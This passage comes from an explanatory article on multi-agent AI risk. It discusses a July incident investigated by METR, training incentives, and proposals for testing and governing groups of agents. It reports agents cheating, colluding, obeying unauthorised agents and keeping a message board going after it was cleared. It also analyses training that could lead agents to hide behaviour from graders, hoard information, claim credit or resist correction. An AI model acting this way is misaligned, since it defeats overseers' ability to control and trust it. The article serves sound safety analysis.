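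He calls the Hugging Face incident mixed evidence for this. Agents mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck, as the first reason predicts, but over several days the group kept to the modest goal of passing its tests. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones once an agent tries to spread them.

To support his third reason, Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared an early message board without detecting it, and that agents later set up another. But METR's timeline suggests that similar agents in the same position had the same idea independently. OpenAI erased the old messages before it started the July runs, and the agent that created the main board didn't know that others had started one five hours earlier. This is better evidence of correlated behaviour than of a group that persisted after the messages were erased.

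Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate for now. He adds that their result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through hidden associations in text, which Anderson expects to be much harder to filter.

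How agents communicate affects whether a harmful idea spreads among them. In an invented example, each agent that adopts the idea messages 20 others, and 10% of them adopt it too. Each carrier then produces two more, and the idea spreads. A filter that blocks 60% of the messages cuts the average to 0.8 new carriers, so the idea dies out. If each carrier instead posts on a board that 1,000 agents read, the same adoption rate produces 100 new carriers, and a filter would have to block more than 99% of the posts to stop the spread. Tests on agents that exchange private messages may therefore underestimate the risk for agents that share a board.

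### What training rewards

Developers train agents to cooperate. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents in July. Redwood Research, which assumes that OpenAI rewards subagents for their team's performance, similarly warns that the habit of coordinating can carry over to situations where nobody wants it.

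*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Rewarding an agent in training for doing what its orchestrator asks doesn't teach it the difference. On the July message board, agents accepted assignments from strangers and sometimes asked one another what was allowed.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution would make it less inclined to drop its task for another agent's. It would also bring back the credit assignment problem, this time with agents that can influence how their work looks. If only the agent that fixes a bug earns the reward, an agent with a useful clue does better by keeping it to itself. Anderson expects agents trained this way to take credit for others' work, let others do the hard parts, and disguise their contributions so that nobody can copy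 them.

Competitive training can teach agents to exploit others, as with the business training that Anthropic dropped. Anderson adds that an agent trained to hold on to its goal against hostile rivals may also resist correction by its owner. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes the related point that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

| Training rewards | Intended result | Failure it invites |
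|---|---|---|
| Deference and team results | Agents that work well together | Collusion, or obedience to the wrong agent |
| Individual contribution | Agents that do their share | Hoarding information and claiming credit |
| Beating other agents | Agents that are hard to exploit | Conflict, exploitation and resistance to correction |

Adding a grader model that penalises bad behaviour during training doesn't remove these incentives. As long as the behaviour earns a high reward when undetected, training also favours agents that hide it from the grader. Anderson suggests that token limits could accidentally have a similar effect, because they push agents towards short messages that people can't read.

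These predictions come mostly from reasoning about incentives, and the evidence for them is uneven. Competitive training has a documented failure. The deference explanation for July rests on what OpenAI believes about its training, and METR didn't investigate the cause. For individual credit among language-model agents, Anderson offers a hypothetical example from automated research.

### Testing and governing groups

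Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in any of these cards, apart from some basic tests of group ability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. Tests of ability are useful, but they don't show how a group will behave.

Shen and colleagues' design could fill part of that gap, since it compares the same model working alone and in an organisation. Developers would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of work, because Opus 4.5's results differed between the hospital and news projects. The arrangement of the agents may matter less. When the researchers varied the structure, size and roles of 90 consultancies, the difference between the organisation and the single model didn't depend strongly on any of them.

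Tests for correlated failure need many situations more than many agents. If 1 in 100 situations makes every copy fail, a tester needs about 300 different situations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Testing 300 copies in a single situation gives only a 1% chance.

Using **varied models** makes it less likely that all agents fail together, and a different model monitors an agent better than a copy of the same model does. But the July agents ran on two OpenAI models, and copies of both took part, so using two models from one developer was not enough. Variety can also make disputes harder to settle.

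**Agent identity** would let agents check who sent a message. The July group invented its own version after one agent mistakenly impersonated another. At least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. A signature proved that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, but not that the agent had authority to give orders. One agent followed a signed instruction without checking the signature. An identity system would need to record whom each agent works for and what it may ask of others, and agents would have to check this information. Agents could then build reputations, provided one with a bad record couldn't just get a new identity.

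**Dispute rules** can stop agents from overwriting one another's work. The July agents used "hold" and "veto" messages. One agent waited for objections before taking over a missing agent's job, and another announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. These rules also made the group better at cheating, so a person who can stop the work is still needed. Developers can also prevent some disputes by separating the agents' tasks. In the advertising example, separate budgets alone would make both agents wait for the manager.

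**Liability** determines who has a reason to pay for precautions. Suppose agents from three companies together cause damage worth 900, and any one company could have prevented it with a check that costs 400. If a court splits the damage equally, each company would have to spend 400 to avoid paying 300, so none has a financial reason to run the check. A company liable for the full 900 would have one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that developers, operators and users can all have claims on the same agent, and that deciding whose interests come first isn't a purely technical question.

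Courts and regulators would also need to know what happened. METR's team used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to analyse less than a week of activity. OpenAI invited the investigators, agreed the questions with them and chose the dates they could examine. It could also remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and made no undisclosed redactions that were important to METR's conclusions.

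METR wants future investigations to also establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs caused it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive. The reader proposed that, if companies don't grant full access voluntarily, the law should require it after incidents above a set severity, as it does after air crashes. Such a law would make access to the facts depend less on a company's goodwill, but it would apply only after a group of agents had already done harm.
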